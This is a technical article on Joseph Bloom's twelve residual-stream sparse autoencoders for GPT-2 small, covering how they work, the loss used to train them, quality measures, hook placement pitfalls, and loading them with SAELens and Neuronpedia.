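# Joseph Bloom's residual-stream sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small: training, measured quality and use in later research

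## GPT-2 small, its residual stream and sparse autoencoders

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 language models that OpenAI built in 2019. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom, a former computational biologist working on AI interpretability, released a sparse autoencoder for each of its twelve layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that takes a snapshot of a larger network's internal activity, which is several hundred numbers with no evident meaning, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list called the dictionary. Many entries match something a person can name. One in Bloom's set responds to the word "President", and another to short passages of thanks or apology. Researchers were still using the set in 2026 as a ready-made inventory of what GPT-2 small represents.

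### The model and its running sum

At every position in a text, GPT-2 gives each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained the model on slightly over 8 million web pages, gathered by following links that Reddit users had upvoted (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The paper listed 117 million, a figure that still appears, but OpenAI later attributed it to a counting error.

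When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it released only the small model because it feared misuse of the largest one. Researchers therefore had GPT-2 small early, it runs on modest hardware, and they have published many results about it. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how it completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, and sorted them into seven classes, but they also reported gaps in this explanation. Researchers can still check new tools tried on GPT-2 small against such findings, which is one reason *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and task, although the model gets only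 about 80% of the sentences right.

Inside GPT-2 small, each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers that the model has learned for that token. The model adds a second learned vector for the token's position in the text. It has a separate one for each of the 1,024 positions it can handle, an arrangement known as learned absolute position embeddings. Then come the twelve layers. Each has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time, and each block adds its own 768-number output to the vector. Counting layers from 0, the vector that enters layer $N$ is

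$$x_N = \text{token} + \text{position} + \sum_{l=0}^{N-1} \left(\text{attention}_l + \text{feedforward}_l\right).$$

The vector entering layer 6 is thus the two starting vectors plus twelve additions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and the numbers in it activations. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change from one text to the next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into its 50,257 probabilities.

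Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal units, or neurons, and all of them write into the same residual stream, which has only 768 dimensions.

### More features than dimensions

Reading a network's activations one unit at a time mostly fails, because neurons often fire for unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even harder to read this way because it has no neurons. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices, so rotating the whole 768-dimensional space and the matrices to match would change the numbers in the stream without changing the model's behavior. Nothing therefore makes any single coordinate more meaningful than any other direction in the space.

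Superposition is a likely reason that individual neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A feature here means any property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Arabic or the current token being a surname. The word has no agreed definition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) without insisting on any of them. If the model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, 768 dimensions have room for only 768 features at right angles to one another. In superposition, the model stores more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly.

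Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed superposition in a network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

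Features stored in the pentagon arrangement interfere with each other. The five arrows have length 1, are labelled A to E in order, and point 72° apart. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow. If only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1.00 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The false readings are interference. The network can easily remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only A. If A and C are both present at strength 1, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 pointing exactly along B, so the strongest reading is for B, which is absent. The same steps then leave only B.

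The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, any given pair occurs together on about one input in a hundred. A high-dimensional space also has room for far more features than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied toy networks, and were unsure how far this carries over to real language models. Nobody knows how many features GPT-2 small has. The 24,576 entries in each of Bloom's dictionaries (32 times 768) are a design choice.

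### What a sparse autoencoder does

Recovering features from a stored vector is harder than storing them. In the pentagon, A and C both at full strength produce the same two numbers as B alone at 0.62, so choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about which is more plausible. A sparse autoencoder assumes that few features are present at once, so it favours explanations with a small total activation. If A and C were the active features, it would wrongly choose B. The method relies on this mistake being uncommon when features really are rare.

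The autoencoder first compares the activation vector with each of its learned patterns and gives each pattern a score, which is zero if the pattern does not match. It then multiplies each pattern's output direction by its score and adds up the results. The sum is its reconstruction of the original vector. Each pattern, together with its direction, is called a latent. Bloom's release post calls these units "features", but a latent may not correspond to a feature that the model itself represents, so it is useful to distinguish the two terms.

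During training the language model stays frozen and only the autoencoder changes. The loss is the squared difference between the original vector and the reconstruction, plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a coefficient. With a large coefficient, only a handful of latents fire on each token and they tend to be easier to interpret, but the reconstruction loses detail. Reducing the coefficient improves the reconstruction but makes more latents fire. Without the penalty, nothing in the loss favours interpretable directions.

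Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, measured this conflict on Pythia-410M, another small open model. They took pairs of John-and-Mary sentences that differed in one name, copied latent activations from one sentence into the model's run on the other, a few latents at a time, and measured how quickly the predictions approached those for the first sentence. Sparse dictionaries needed fewer swaps than principal components, a standard way of decomposing data, to move the predictions equally close. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not show this advantage. But sparser dictionaries left the final predictions further from the target, because swapping latents could not transfer the information lost in reconstruction.

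That paper appeared in September 2023 and covered the residual streams of two Pythia models. It also scored latents on how well a written description predicted when they fired. The latents scored much higher than the alternatives in early layers, but the improvement was minimal by the last layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October. Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are made of such features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

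### Four measures

Discussions of Bloom's dictionaries often refer to L0, the average number of latents active on a token, and variance explained, the share of the activations' spread around their mean that the reconstruction captures.

The other two concern the language model's own predictions. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50% scores 0.69 nats, and one that gave it 10% scores 2.30. GPT-2 small averages about 3.3 nats on the web text Bloom used, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 27 every time. Substituted loss is the cross-entropy loss after replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and running the remaining layers on the reconstructions.

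Here is a made-up case with two tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 40 | 60 | L0 = 50 |
| Squared distance of the activation from the mean | 90 | 110 | 200 in total |
| Squared error of the reconstruction | 4 | 6 | 10 in total, so variance explained = 95% |
| Probability of the right token, original activations | 50% | 10% | loss = 1.50 |
| Probability of the right token, reconstructions | 40% | 10% | substituted loss = 1.61 |

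Using the reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.11 nats, which is equivalent to multiplying the right token's probability by about 0.9 on every token. This increase could not have been predicted from variance explained, because that metric weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and later layers may depend heavily on a direction with little variance. The 5% of variance that the reconstruction misses might be noise, or it might encode something later layers need, such as the name "Mary".

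### The release

Bloom trained the dictionaries in the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS), which pairs newcomers with established researchers. His mentors were Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper on the residual stream, and Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the study that found the 26 attention heads. Bloom released the weights on 2 February 2024 with a post he described as fairly informal, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. When a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations, the model's loss is between 3.3 and 3.6 nats, depending on the layer.

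Bloom chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively, and although it is not very capable, it had become a "prototypical object of study". The residual stream was a good target because it holds the total of everything the model has computed so far. Bloom compared this to the logit lens, which converts the stream at a middle layer directly into next-token predictions. Dictionaries at successive layers might also show how the model builds later features out of earlier ones. Bloom gave all twelve dictionaries the same size so that differences between layers would reflect the model and not the dictionary.

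Soon after the post, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internals of language models, had put more than 3,000 latents from each layer online. Its operator did not know how to credit the work and made up the label RES-JB, for "residuals by Joseph Bloom". Papers adopted the label and call the layer 6 dictionary 6-res-jb.

Bloom hoped sparse autoencoders could play a role in AI research like that of DNA or mRNA sequencing in biology. Knowing an organism's genome does not by itself cure a disease or let anyone alter the organism at will, but much of modern biology relies on databases that relate genes and their products to things people care about, such as cancer, and some therapies would never have been thought of without them. Bloom argued that a list of what a network represents might be similarly useful, and that some problems with AI systems might be tractable only with such a list.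 Bloom also valued the method because it is unsupervised. Nobody has to guess in advance which concepts the model uses, so the list can still be useful if its makers are wrong about how models think.

Bloom applied the analogy's demanding standard to the release. If the DNA doesn't work when it goes back into the bacterium, one can't be sure the sequencer is reading it correctly. A commenter under the post objected that a 0.3-nat rise in loss was substantial, roughly the gap between Pythia-410M and a model nearly seven times its size. One reply fairly pointed out that the losses being compared came from different texts and tokenizers. Bloom still conceded the main point and offered to change "pretty good" to pretty good compared with earlier attempts. One or two wrong base pairs can kill a bacterium, Bloom wrote, so small errors in a fairly accurate measurement may still have large consequences.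 Sequencing laboratories also repeat their runs many times, and Bloom thought interpretability researchers should likewise train many autoencoders on the same model and check whether they find the same features.

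## What each of the twelve dictionaries reads, stores and returns

Each of Bloom's dictionaries is four arrays of numbers, and running one on a token takes two matrix multiplications. Let $x$ be the row of 768 numbers in the residual stream at the point where the dictionary reads. The autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((x - b_{\text{dec}})\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = f\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

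The encoder first subtracts the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, a learned vector of 768 numbers, from the input vector. It then multiplies the result by the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has a column of 768 weights for each latent, so a latent scores high when the result matches its column. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each latent's score by a fixed amount, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. This gives $f$, a list of 24,576 activations, of which only a few dozen are above zero on a typical token in the middle layers. The second formula rebuilds the input vector from the latents' directions, which are the rows of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the decoder bias back.

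The same $b_{\text{dec}}$ appears in both formulas, which is what Bloom means by a tied decoder bias. Activation vectors do not centre on zero, so the encoder subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, a typical vector, and the latents describe how each token's vector differs from it. If no latent fires, or if a researcher switches them all off, the autoencoder returns $b_{\text{dec}}$ rather than zeros.

Not every autoencoder subtracts the bias from its input, and this step is easy to get wrong when moving weights between codebases. In the comments under the release post, Bloom reported very bad results from another researcher's Pythia dictionary and blamed a missing subtraction. The other researcher's code did subtract the bias, so Bloom's conversion of the weights became the suspected cause. Bloom's fix, adding the bias by hand, helped with some of that researcher's dictionaries but not others.

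Every row of the decoder matrix has length 1, a constraint that *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) lists among the properties of this release. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower its sparsity penalty and keep the same reconstruction by doubling a direction's length and halving its activation. Because of the constraint, an activation of 4 means the latent adds a vector of length 4 to the reconstruction, so two activations in the same layer are directly comparable. Activations from different layers are not, because the vectors in the stream get longer with depth. A large activation also need not have a large effect on the model's predictions, since later layers may barely respond to that direction.

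### A two-dimensional example

In a small example, the stream has two dimensions, and the autoencoder has three latents, A, B and C, and a decoder bias of (1, 2). Subtracting the bias from the incoming vector (4, 6) leaves (3, 4). The latents' scores for this vector are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder column | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Encoder bias | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Decoder row (direction) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
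| Raw score for (3, 4) | −1 | 1 | 14 |
| Score after the encoder bias | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Activation after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Only C fires. The reconstruction is 4 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 2) = (3.4, 5.2), which is a distance of 1 from the original. C is the right latent, but its activation is too low. The vector (3, 4) lies exactly along C's direction and has length 5, while C's activation is only 4. Real sparse autoencoders also tend to produce activations that are too low, because the sparsity penalty pulls every activation down. A commenter under the release post noted that Bloom's reconstructions are shorter than the originals, more so in later layers.

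The encoder columns in the table differ from the decoder rows. Bloom's dictionaries also have this property, called untied weights. If the example reused the decoder rows as encoder columns, the raw scores for (3, 4) would be 3, 4 and 5, and all three latents would respond to an input that is purely C. Silencing A and B would require encoder biases of −3 and −4, but then A alone at strength 5 would register only 2, and B alone at strength 5 only 1. Separate encoder weights avoid this by being negative where that helps. For example, A's column has a negative weight on the second coordinate, so a larger second coordinate lowers A's score. Each latent therefore has two vectors, one that turns it on and one that it writes. Researchers normally mean the second when they speak of a latent's direction.

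One matrix multiplication and a ReLU cannot always find the best sparse code for a given set of directions. In the best code, each latent's score depends on what the other active latents already explain, and a single pass does not let latents inhibit one another in this way. Dorrell works out cases where a single pass suffices. These include dictionaries whose directions are all at right angles, which can have at most 768 directions in GPT-2 small's stream, and dictionaries in which no two directions have a positive dot product, which can have at most 1,536. Bloom's dictionaries each have 24,576 directions, so their encoders would only approximate the best choice of latents even if every direction were exactly right.

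### How large the set is

The encoder and decoder matrices have 768 × 24,576 = 18,874,368 entries each. Adding the 24,576 encoder biases and 768 decoder biases gives 37,774,080 parameters per dictionary. The twelve dictionaries together have about 453 million parameters, more than three and a half times as many as GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million.

The twelve dictionaries together hold 294,912 latents. They probably detect fewer distinct properties than that, because Bloom trained each dictionary separately and neighbouring layers share much of the residual stream. A property that the model represents from layer 3 to layer 8 may well have a latent in each of those six dictionaries. In the release post, Bloom included automatic detection of such duplicates in a list of starter projects.

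### Where each dictionary reads

Bloom's code took its activations from TransformerLens, a Python library that Neel Nanda created for looking inside language models. The library attaches a named hook to each intermediate value in the model so that a user can read or change it. Bloom's dictionaries read the hooks named `blocks.N.hook_resid_pre`, with N from 0 to 11. Here `resid_pre` means the residual stream before the block, so dictionary N reads the input to block N.

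The last dictionary, for layer 11, reads the residual stream just before block 11, so its input includes the outputs of blocks 0 to 10. None of the twelve reads the stream after block 11, which the model turns into its predictions, so the set does not cover what the last block adds.

The layer 0 dictionary reads only the token vector plus the position vector. No attention block has yet added information from neighbouring words, so the same token at the same position produces the same activations in every text. This is useful for checking the labels that language models write for these latents. For example, Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB 14492* shows two labels for one layer 0 latent. GPT-3.5 described it as "specific numerical values", while GPT-4o mini's more detailed label mentions "weights, counts, or measures". At layer 0, the latent's activation cannot depend on whether a number is a weight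 or a count unless the token itself indicates which it is, so the more detailed label probably describes the texts in which the numbers appeared.

### Reading one block too late

TransformerLens has a second hook, `hook_resid_post`, for the stream after a block. Nothing happens between one block and the next, so the stream after block 8 is the stream before block 9, and it belongs to the layer 9 dictionary. It is easy to feed it to the layer 8 dictionary by mistake, because the dictionaries that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 small's stream read the hook after the block, as the page *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* shows. OpenAI's layer 6 therefore matches Bloom's layer 7, and comparing "layer 6" in the two sets compares two different places in the model.

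Copying code can also lead someone to capture the wrong block's output. SAELens, the library that most directly supports Bloom's dictionaries, includes a recipe in its *Usage Guide* for people who run their models without TransformerLens. The recipe correctly passes the output of block 12 of Gemma 2 to a layer 12 autoencoder. Someone who adapts it to Bloom's layer 8 dictionary has to capture the output of block 7.

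The mistake produces no error message, because both vectors have 768 numbers. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the next block adds (3, −2) to the stream, making it (7, 4). The same autoencoder then gives an activation of 3 for A, which was inactive before, and 6 for C, which is higher than before. The reconstruction is (7.6, 6.8), and the error grows from 1 to about 2.9.

Dorrell measured the effect on Bloom's layer 8 dictionary by applying the dictionary unchanged to the stream at other layers and recording the share of variance that the reconstruction missed. The test text was 512 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that Bloom trained on.

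| Stream entering layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the layer 8 dictionary leaves unexplained | 77% | 47% | 30% | 14% | 25% | 138% |

The column for layer 9 shows the off-by-one mistake. Unexplained variance nearly doubles to 25%, which could still be mistaken for the result of a working autoencoder of middling quality. Reading activations two layers too late gives a worse result than returning the average activation for every token, which would leave 100% of the variance unexplained.

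Dorrell also ran a finer test, based on the paper's theory that a dictionary trained with this kind of penalty should not contain a latent that fires only when another latent is firing. At layer 8, Dorrell found no such pairs among the latents that fire on more than 0.5% of tokens. Applying the dictionary at other layers produced 146 pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and 3 at layer 10. There were none at layers 7 and 9, so even this test does not detect when the dictionary is applied one block out of place.

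Further from layer 8, some latents change their behaviour completely. In the first 40 positions of a passage, latent 16021 fires on 6% to 38% of tokens at layer 8, depending on position, and on every token at layer 6. After those positions it almost never fires at layer 8. Latent 5402 fires on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 and 84–99% at layer 10. Labels given to these latents at layer 8 would be useless at those other layers. Dorrell tested only one dictionary, so the exact figures may not carry over to the other eleven, and measured variance, not the language model's loss.

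### Files, identifiers and latent numbers

Bloom first published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in the repository *jbloom/GPT2-Small-SAEs*. To load a dictionary from it, a user had to copy Bloom's training code, which Bloom described as "pretty crazy right now", and call a loader class that set up the language model, the autoencoder and a supply of text together.

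A second repository, *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, holds copies that no longer need the old code. It has a folder for each hook, such as `blocks.2.hook_resid_pre`, with three files: a short configuration file, the weights, and the logarithm of how often each latent fires. The weights take up 151 MB (37.8 million numbers at four bytes each), so all twelve dictionaries need about 1.8 GB. The firing-frequency file is 98 kB, with one number per latent. On the base-10 scale that Bloom used for the release post's histograms, −3 means once in a thousand tokens. Latents above −2 are dense by the post's threshold, and dead latents are at the bottom of the scale, so a user can set both aside before looking at any examples.

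The SAELens library grew out of Bloom's training code, and its early documentation, Bloom and Chanin's *SAELens* (2024), used this release as the loading example. In version 6, `SAE.from_pretrained` loads a dictionary from its `release` and `sae_id`. The `release` is `gpt2-small-res-jb` for the whole set, and the `sae_id` names the hook that the dictionary reads, such as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` for layer 8.

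Older code relies on this call returning the autoencoder, its configuration and the firing frequencies. According to SAELens, the version 6 call returns only the autoencoder, and the old form still works with a warning. The example on the reformatted copy's Hugging Face page still uses the old form. A separate method now returns the frequencies, but it is documented under two names. It is `load_from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity` in the migration guide and `from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity` in a guide from the AI company Nous Research. Version 6 also dropped several options that Bloom's recipe relied on, including ghost gradients, an extra training term for reviving dead latents, so the current library can run these dictionaries but can't retrain them the way Bloom did.

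A loaded dictionary's `encode` method computes $f$, `decode` turns $f$ back into a 768-number vector, and `forward` does both. SAELens can also insert the dictionary into the running model, so that later layers receive $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$. If `use_error_term` is on, SAELens adds the reconstruction error back in, so the model behaves exactly as it would without the dictionary unless the user changes a latent.

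Neuronpedia identifies each latent by model, dictionary and index. For example, latent 1681 in the layer 5 dictionary, which responds to text about Star Wars, has the address gpt2-small, 5-res-jb, 1681. Latent 1681 in the layer 6 dictionary is unrelated, because the order of latents within a dictionary is arbitrary. Neuronpedia's layer pages, such as *6-RES-JB*, give the reformatted repository as their source, so an index on the site should refer to the same latent that SAELens loads. The dashboards use 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens will have about three examples on its page.

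The main release is called gpt2-small-res-jb in SAELens and gpt2sm-res-jb on Neuronpedia. A separate release with a similar name, gpt2-small-res-jb-feature-splitting, contains smaller dictionaries for layer 8 only. The four that Dorrell used have between 768 and 6,144 latents. Latent numbers in the feature-splitting release don't correspond to those in the main release.

### What a user has to match

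Bloom trained on passages of 128 tokens, and Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* lists 128 as the dictionary's context size. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, but reconstruction gets much worse beyond position 128, so anyone with longer texts should split them before running the model. SAELens stores the context size and hook name with the loaded dictionary, in `sae.cfg.metadata`. Printing the hook name is the quickest way to avoid reading activations one block too late.

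Users also have to decide how to handle the beginning-of-sequence token. By default, TransformerLens adds it to the front of text passed as a string, but not to input that is already a list of token numbers. The documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* explains this default by saying that attention heads often use the first position as a resting place and lose information from the token there. In GPT-2 small, the vector at the beginning-of-sequence token is far longer than the others. Dorrell calls these vectors outliers and drops them before measuring. One example in SAELens' guide, written for Gemma 2, also leaves out the first position when averaging the number of active latents. Different choices here may partly explain why Dorrell finds 14% of variance unexplained at layer 8, while the figures in the release post imply about 7%.

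The last thing to match is the processing that TransformerLens applies to a model's weights when it loads them. By default, its older loader changes several weights to make the model easier to study, without changing its predictions. Most of these steps also leave the residual stream unchanged. For instance, centring the final matrix changes only the scores that the model computes after the stream ends, and folding layer normalisation into neighbouring weights changes how blocks read the stream. However, one step does change the stream. Every block in GPT-2 small subtracts the average of the stream's 768 numbers before using them, so TransformerLens removes that average from everything that writes to the stream. This doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it changes the input to an autoencoder, which reads the raw numbers.

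Sources conflict on whether to load GPT-2 small with processed weights. SAELens' *Usage Guide* recommends loading models without processing, saying that most autoencoders learned from raw activations and that the default "may break your SAE". SAELens' *Training SAEs* likewise says that it is often best to switch centring off when training a new autoencoder. But Bloom's dictionaries date from a time when people ordinarily loaded GPT-2 small with TransformerLens' processed loader, and the Nous Research guide pairs them with that loader at its default settings. The processed weights are therefore the likelier match, though this does not prove that Bloom trained on them. The choice matters more since TransformerLens released version 3, because its recommended loader keeps the raw weights, and a user who wants the old numbers has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

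A user can settle this for any one layer by running the same 128-token passages of web text through both versions of the model, encoding the stream with the dictionary, and comparing the results with the figures in the release post. For layer 6, the post reports about 50 active latents per token and a loss of 3.44 nats with the reconstruction spliced in. If both versions come close to those figures, the choice makes little difference at that layer.

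## How the dictionaries were trained

Bloom trained the twelve dictionaries separately with the same settings, so they differ only in which layer supplied the activations. Training adjusts a dictionary's parameters in small steps to reduce a single number, the loss. For one token with activation vector $x$, Bloom's loss was

$$L = \frac{1}{768}\cdot\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{N} \;+\; 0.00008\sum_i f_i \;+\; L_{\text{ghost}}$$

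The first two terms are the reconstruction error and the sparsity (L1) penalty, which has a coefficient of 0.00008. $N$ is the length of the activation vector after subtracting the training batch's mean vector. The last term is the ghost-gradient term, which is zero unless some latents have stopped firing.

Bloom's logs, posted as jbloom in *Jbloom's workspace*, show how large these terms are. They cover eight runs on layer 8 that share the release's settings but differ in dictionary size. One has 24,576 latents, the same number as the released layer 8 dictionary, but is a separate run. At the end of that run, the reconstruction term was 0.0113, the activations summed to 143.2 and the ghost term was 0. The L1 penalty was therefore 0.0115, almost the same size as the reconstruction term, and the total loss was 0.0228.

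### The division by length

Vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth, and Bloom used one L1 coefficient for all twelve layers, so it matters how the loss changes with vector length. Suppose every activation vector in a layer became α times as long without changing direction, and the dictionary scaled its latent activations and reconstructions to match. The L1 penalty would then grow by a factor of α and the squared error by α². Many training codes divide the squared error by a quantity that also grows with length, so the growth of that term depends on the divisor. The last column shows both terms after the length doubles, if each starts at 1.

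| Reconstruction term | Its growth | Growth of the L1 penalty | Push for sparsity | Terms after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | α² | α | weaker | 4 and 2 |
| Squared error ÷ variance | none | α | stronger | 1 and 2 |
| Squared error ÷ length | α | α | unchanged | 2 and 2 |

The scaling of the squared error affects how many latents fire when the vectors get longer. Suppose a vector has a component of length $a$ along one latent's direction, and no other latent overlaps with it. With plain squared error and a coefficient λ, the loss for an activation $f$ is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The latent should therefore stay inactive whenever its component is shorter than λ/2. As the vectors get longer, more components exceed this fixed threshold and more latents fire. Dividing the squared error by $N$ changes the threshold to $\lambda N/2$, which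 grows in proportion to the vectors, so the same latents fire as before. Dividing by the variance, which is roughly $N^2$, makes the threshold grow faster than the vectors, so fewer latents fire.

Readers disagreed about which divisor Bloom's code used. One commenter on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, who had tried to replicate the results, wrote that Bloom divided by the variance and objected that this would automatically give sparsity more weight in layers with larger activations. Another commenter quoted the divisor, `(x_centred**2).sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True).sqrt()`, and asked whether the square root belonged there. This expression gives the length of each token's centred vector. The first commenter would have been essentially right if the code had omitted the square root, because the divisor would then have been the squared length.

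The logged numbers support the reading that the error was divided by the vector's length rather than by the variance. The replicating commenter measured the plain squared error of the released layer 7 dictionary as 0.81 per coordinate, which was 14% of the variance. The full variance is then about 0.81 × 768 / 0.14 ≈ 4,400, and a typical vector has a length of about 67. Dividing 0.81 by the length gives 0.012, and dividing it by the variance gives 0.0002. Bloom's companion run at layer 8 logged 0.0113. The layers differ and the commenter used longer texts, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 60. It is easy to assume that the error was divided by the variance, because the logs of some later runs in *Jbloom's workspace* give the normalisation setting as "variance".

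The commenter who ran the replication recommended using the length of the error instead of its square, so that both terms of the loss grow at the same rate. Bloom's loss already had this property. The total loss still grows with α in both versions, so the commenter thought the learning rate might need adjusting too. Bloom used the same learning rate at every layer.

### What a coefficient of 0.00008 means

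Bloom's coefficient of 0.00008 looks very small next to those in other work, largely because the code averages the squared error over the 768 coordinates, while most researchers sum it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Bloom co-wrote, gives the usual loss as the summed squared error plus λ times the summed activations. Multiplying Bloom's whole loss by 768 turns the average into a sum without changing which parameters minimise the loss, and the coefficient becomes 768 × 0.00008 ≈ 0.061. Conmy had averaged the error in the same way for one-layer models in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, guessing that it would scale better.

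The factor of 768 corrects only for the averaging. Comparing Bloom's setting with a dictionary trained on plain squared error also requires multiplying the coefficient by $N$, which gives about 4 for a typical token at layer 7. With a single latent, a coefficient of 0.061 puts the activation threshold at about 3% of the vector's length. At layer 7, a latent should therefore stay at zero if its component is shorter than about 2, and otherwise its activation should be about 2 less than the component's true length. Real latents overlap, so the actual thresholds will differ, but this effect makes Bloom's reconstructions shorter than the originals.

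### One coefficient for twelve layers

The average number of active latents rises with depth, from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. In the release post, Bloom reports Georg Lang's suggestion that this happens because all layers share the same L1 coefficient. Lang argued that the squared error grows with the square of the activations' length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it. If the activations get longer in later layers, the same coefficient pushes those layers less strongly toward sparsity.

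The argument is correct for plain squared error. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* gives the same derivation and reports that a model's residual vectors are longer in deeper layers. But Bloom's code divides the squared error by the length, so the error and sparsity terms both grow by a factor of α and the effect cancels. If the divisor were the variance, as the commenter thought, the push for sparsity would be stronger in later layers, the opposite of what Lang proposed.

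The published figures also fit Lang's explanation poorly. The number of active latents falls from 71 at layer 9 to 54 at layer 10, although the sum of their activations keeps rising, from 198 to 215 and then to 270 at layer 11. A weaker push for sparsity should also make reconstruction easier, but Bloom remarked that the variance explained still falls with depth.

The more likely cause is a change in the activations. Each block adds to the residual stream, so a vector at layer 9 may need more latents to describe it than a vector at layer 2. Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, tentatively makes a similar suggestion, that the true number of features present increases with depth. The loss could also contribute. The 3% threshold depends on the length of the whole vector, so one or two very long components in a layer would raise the threshold for everything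 else. Separating these causes would take several dictionaries per layer with different coefficients, and the release has one per layer.

### From web text to training batches

Each dictionary was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, or about 2.3 million passages of 128 tokens. GPT-2 small processed each passage, and the training code kept the 768-number vector at the chosen hook for every token.

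Tokens from one passage tend to share a subject, so a batch made of whole passages would repeat the same few properties many times. According to Bloom's logs, each batch had 4,096 tokens, the equivalent of only 32 passages. To mix passages better, the code filled a buffer with the vectors from 4,096 passages (524,288 vectors, or about 1.6 GB), shuffled it, and drew batches from it at random. A batch from a freshly filled buffer contained tokens from about 2,600 different passages. Once training had used half of the buffer, the code ran GPT-2 small on new passages to refill it and shuffled the new vectors in with the old ones.

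A commenter asked why the refill happens at the halfway point. Bloom answered that the approach came from Neel Nanda, who had been told to avoid batches with many tokens from the same text, and that it quickly produces a buffer of vectors from many texts. The commenter also asked about a separate test set, which Bloom didn't keep. Overfitting wasn't a concern because training never reused a vector, 300 million tokens are only a small part of OpenWebText, and Bloom evaluated the dictionaries on fresh passages.

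Training ran for about 73,200 steps of 4,096 tokens each. After an initial warm-up, the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, stayed at 0.0004 until the end. The decoder directions must keep a length of 1 throughout training. The usual method, which Sam Stevens describes in a training guide, is to rescale them after each step. Before the step, the code also removes the part of each direction's gradient that is parallel to it, because that part could only change the direction's length, and the optimiser would otherwise carry it over into later steps.

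### Dead and dense latents

Bloom mainly wanted latents that each fire rarely but do fire. When a latent's score is negative, ReLU outputs zero, and a slight change in the score doesn't alter that, so the encoder gets no gradient. The decoder direction gets none either, because a silent latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction. A latent that is silent on every token, called a dead latent, therefore has almost no way to recover, and it makes the dictionary effectively smaller than its nominal size.

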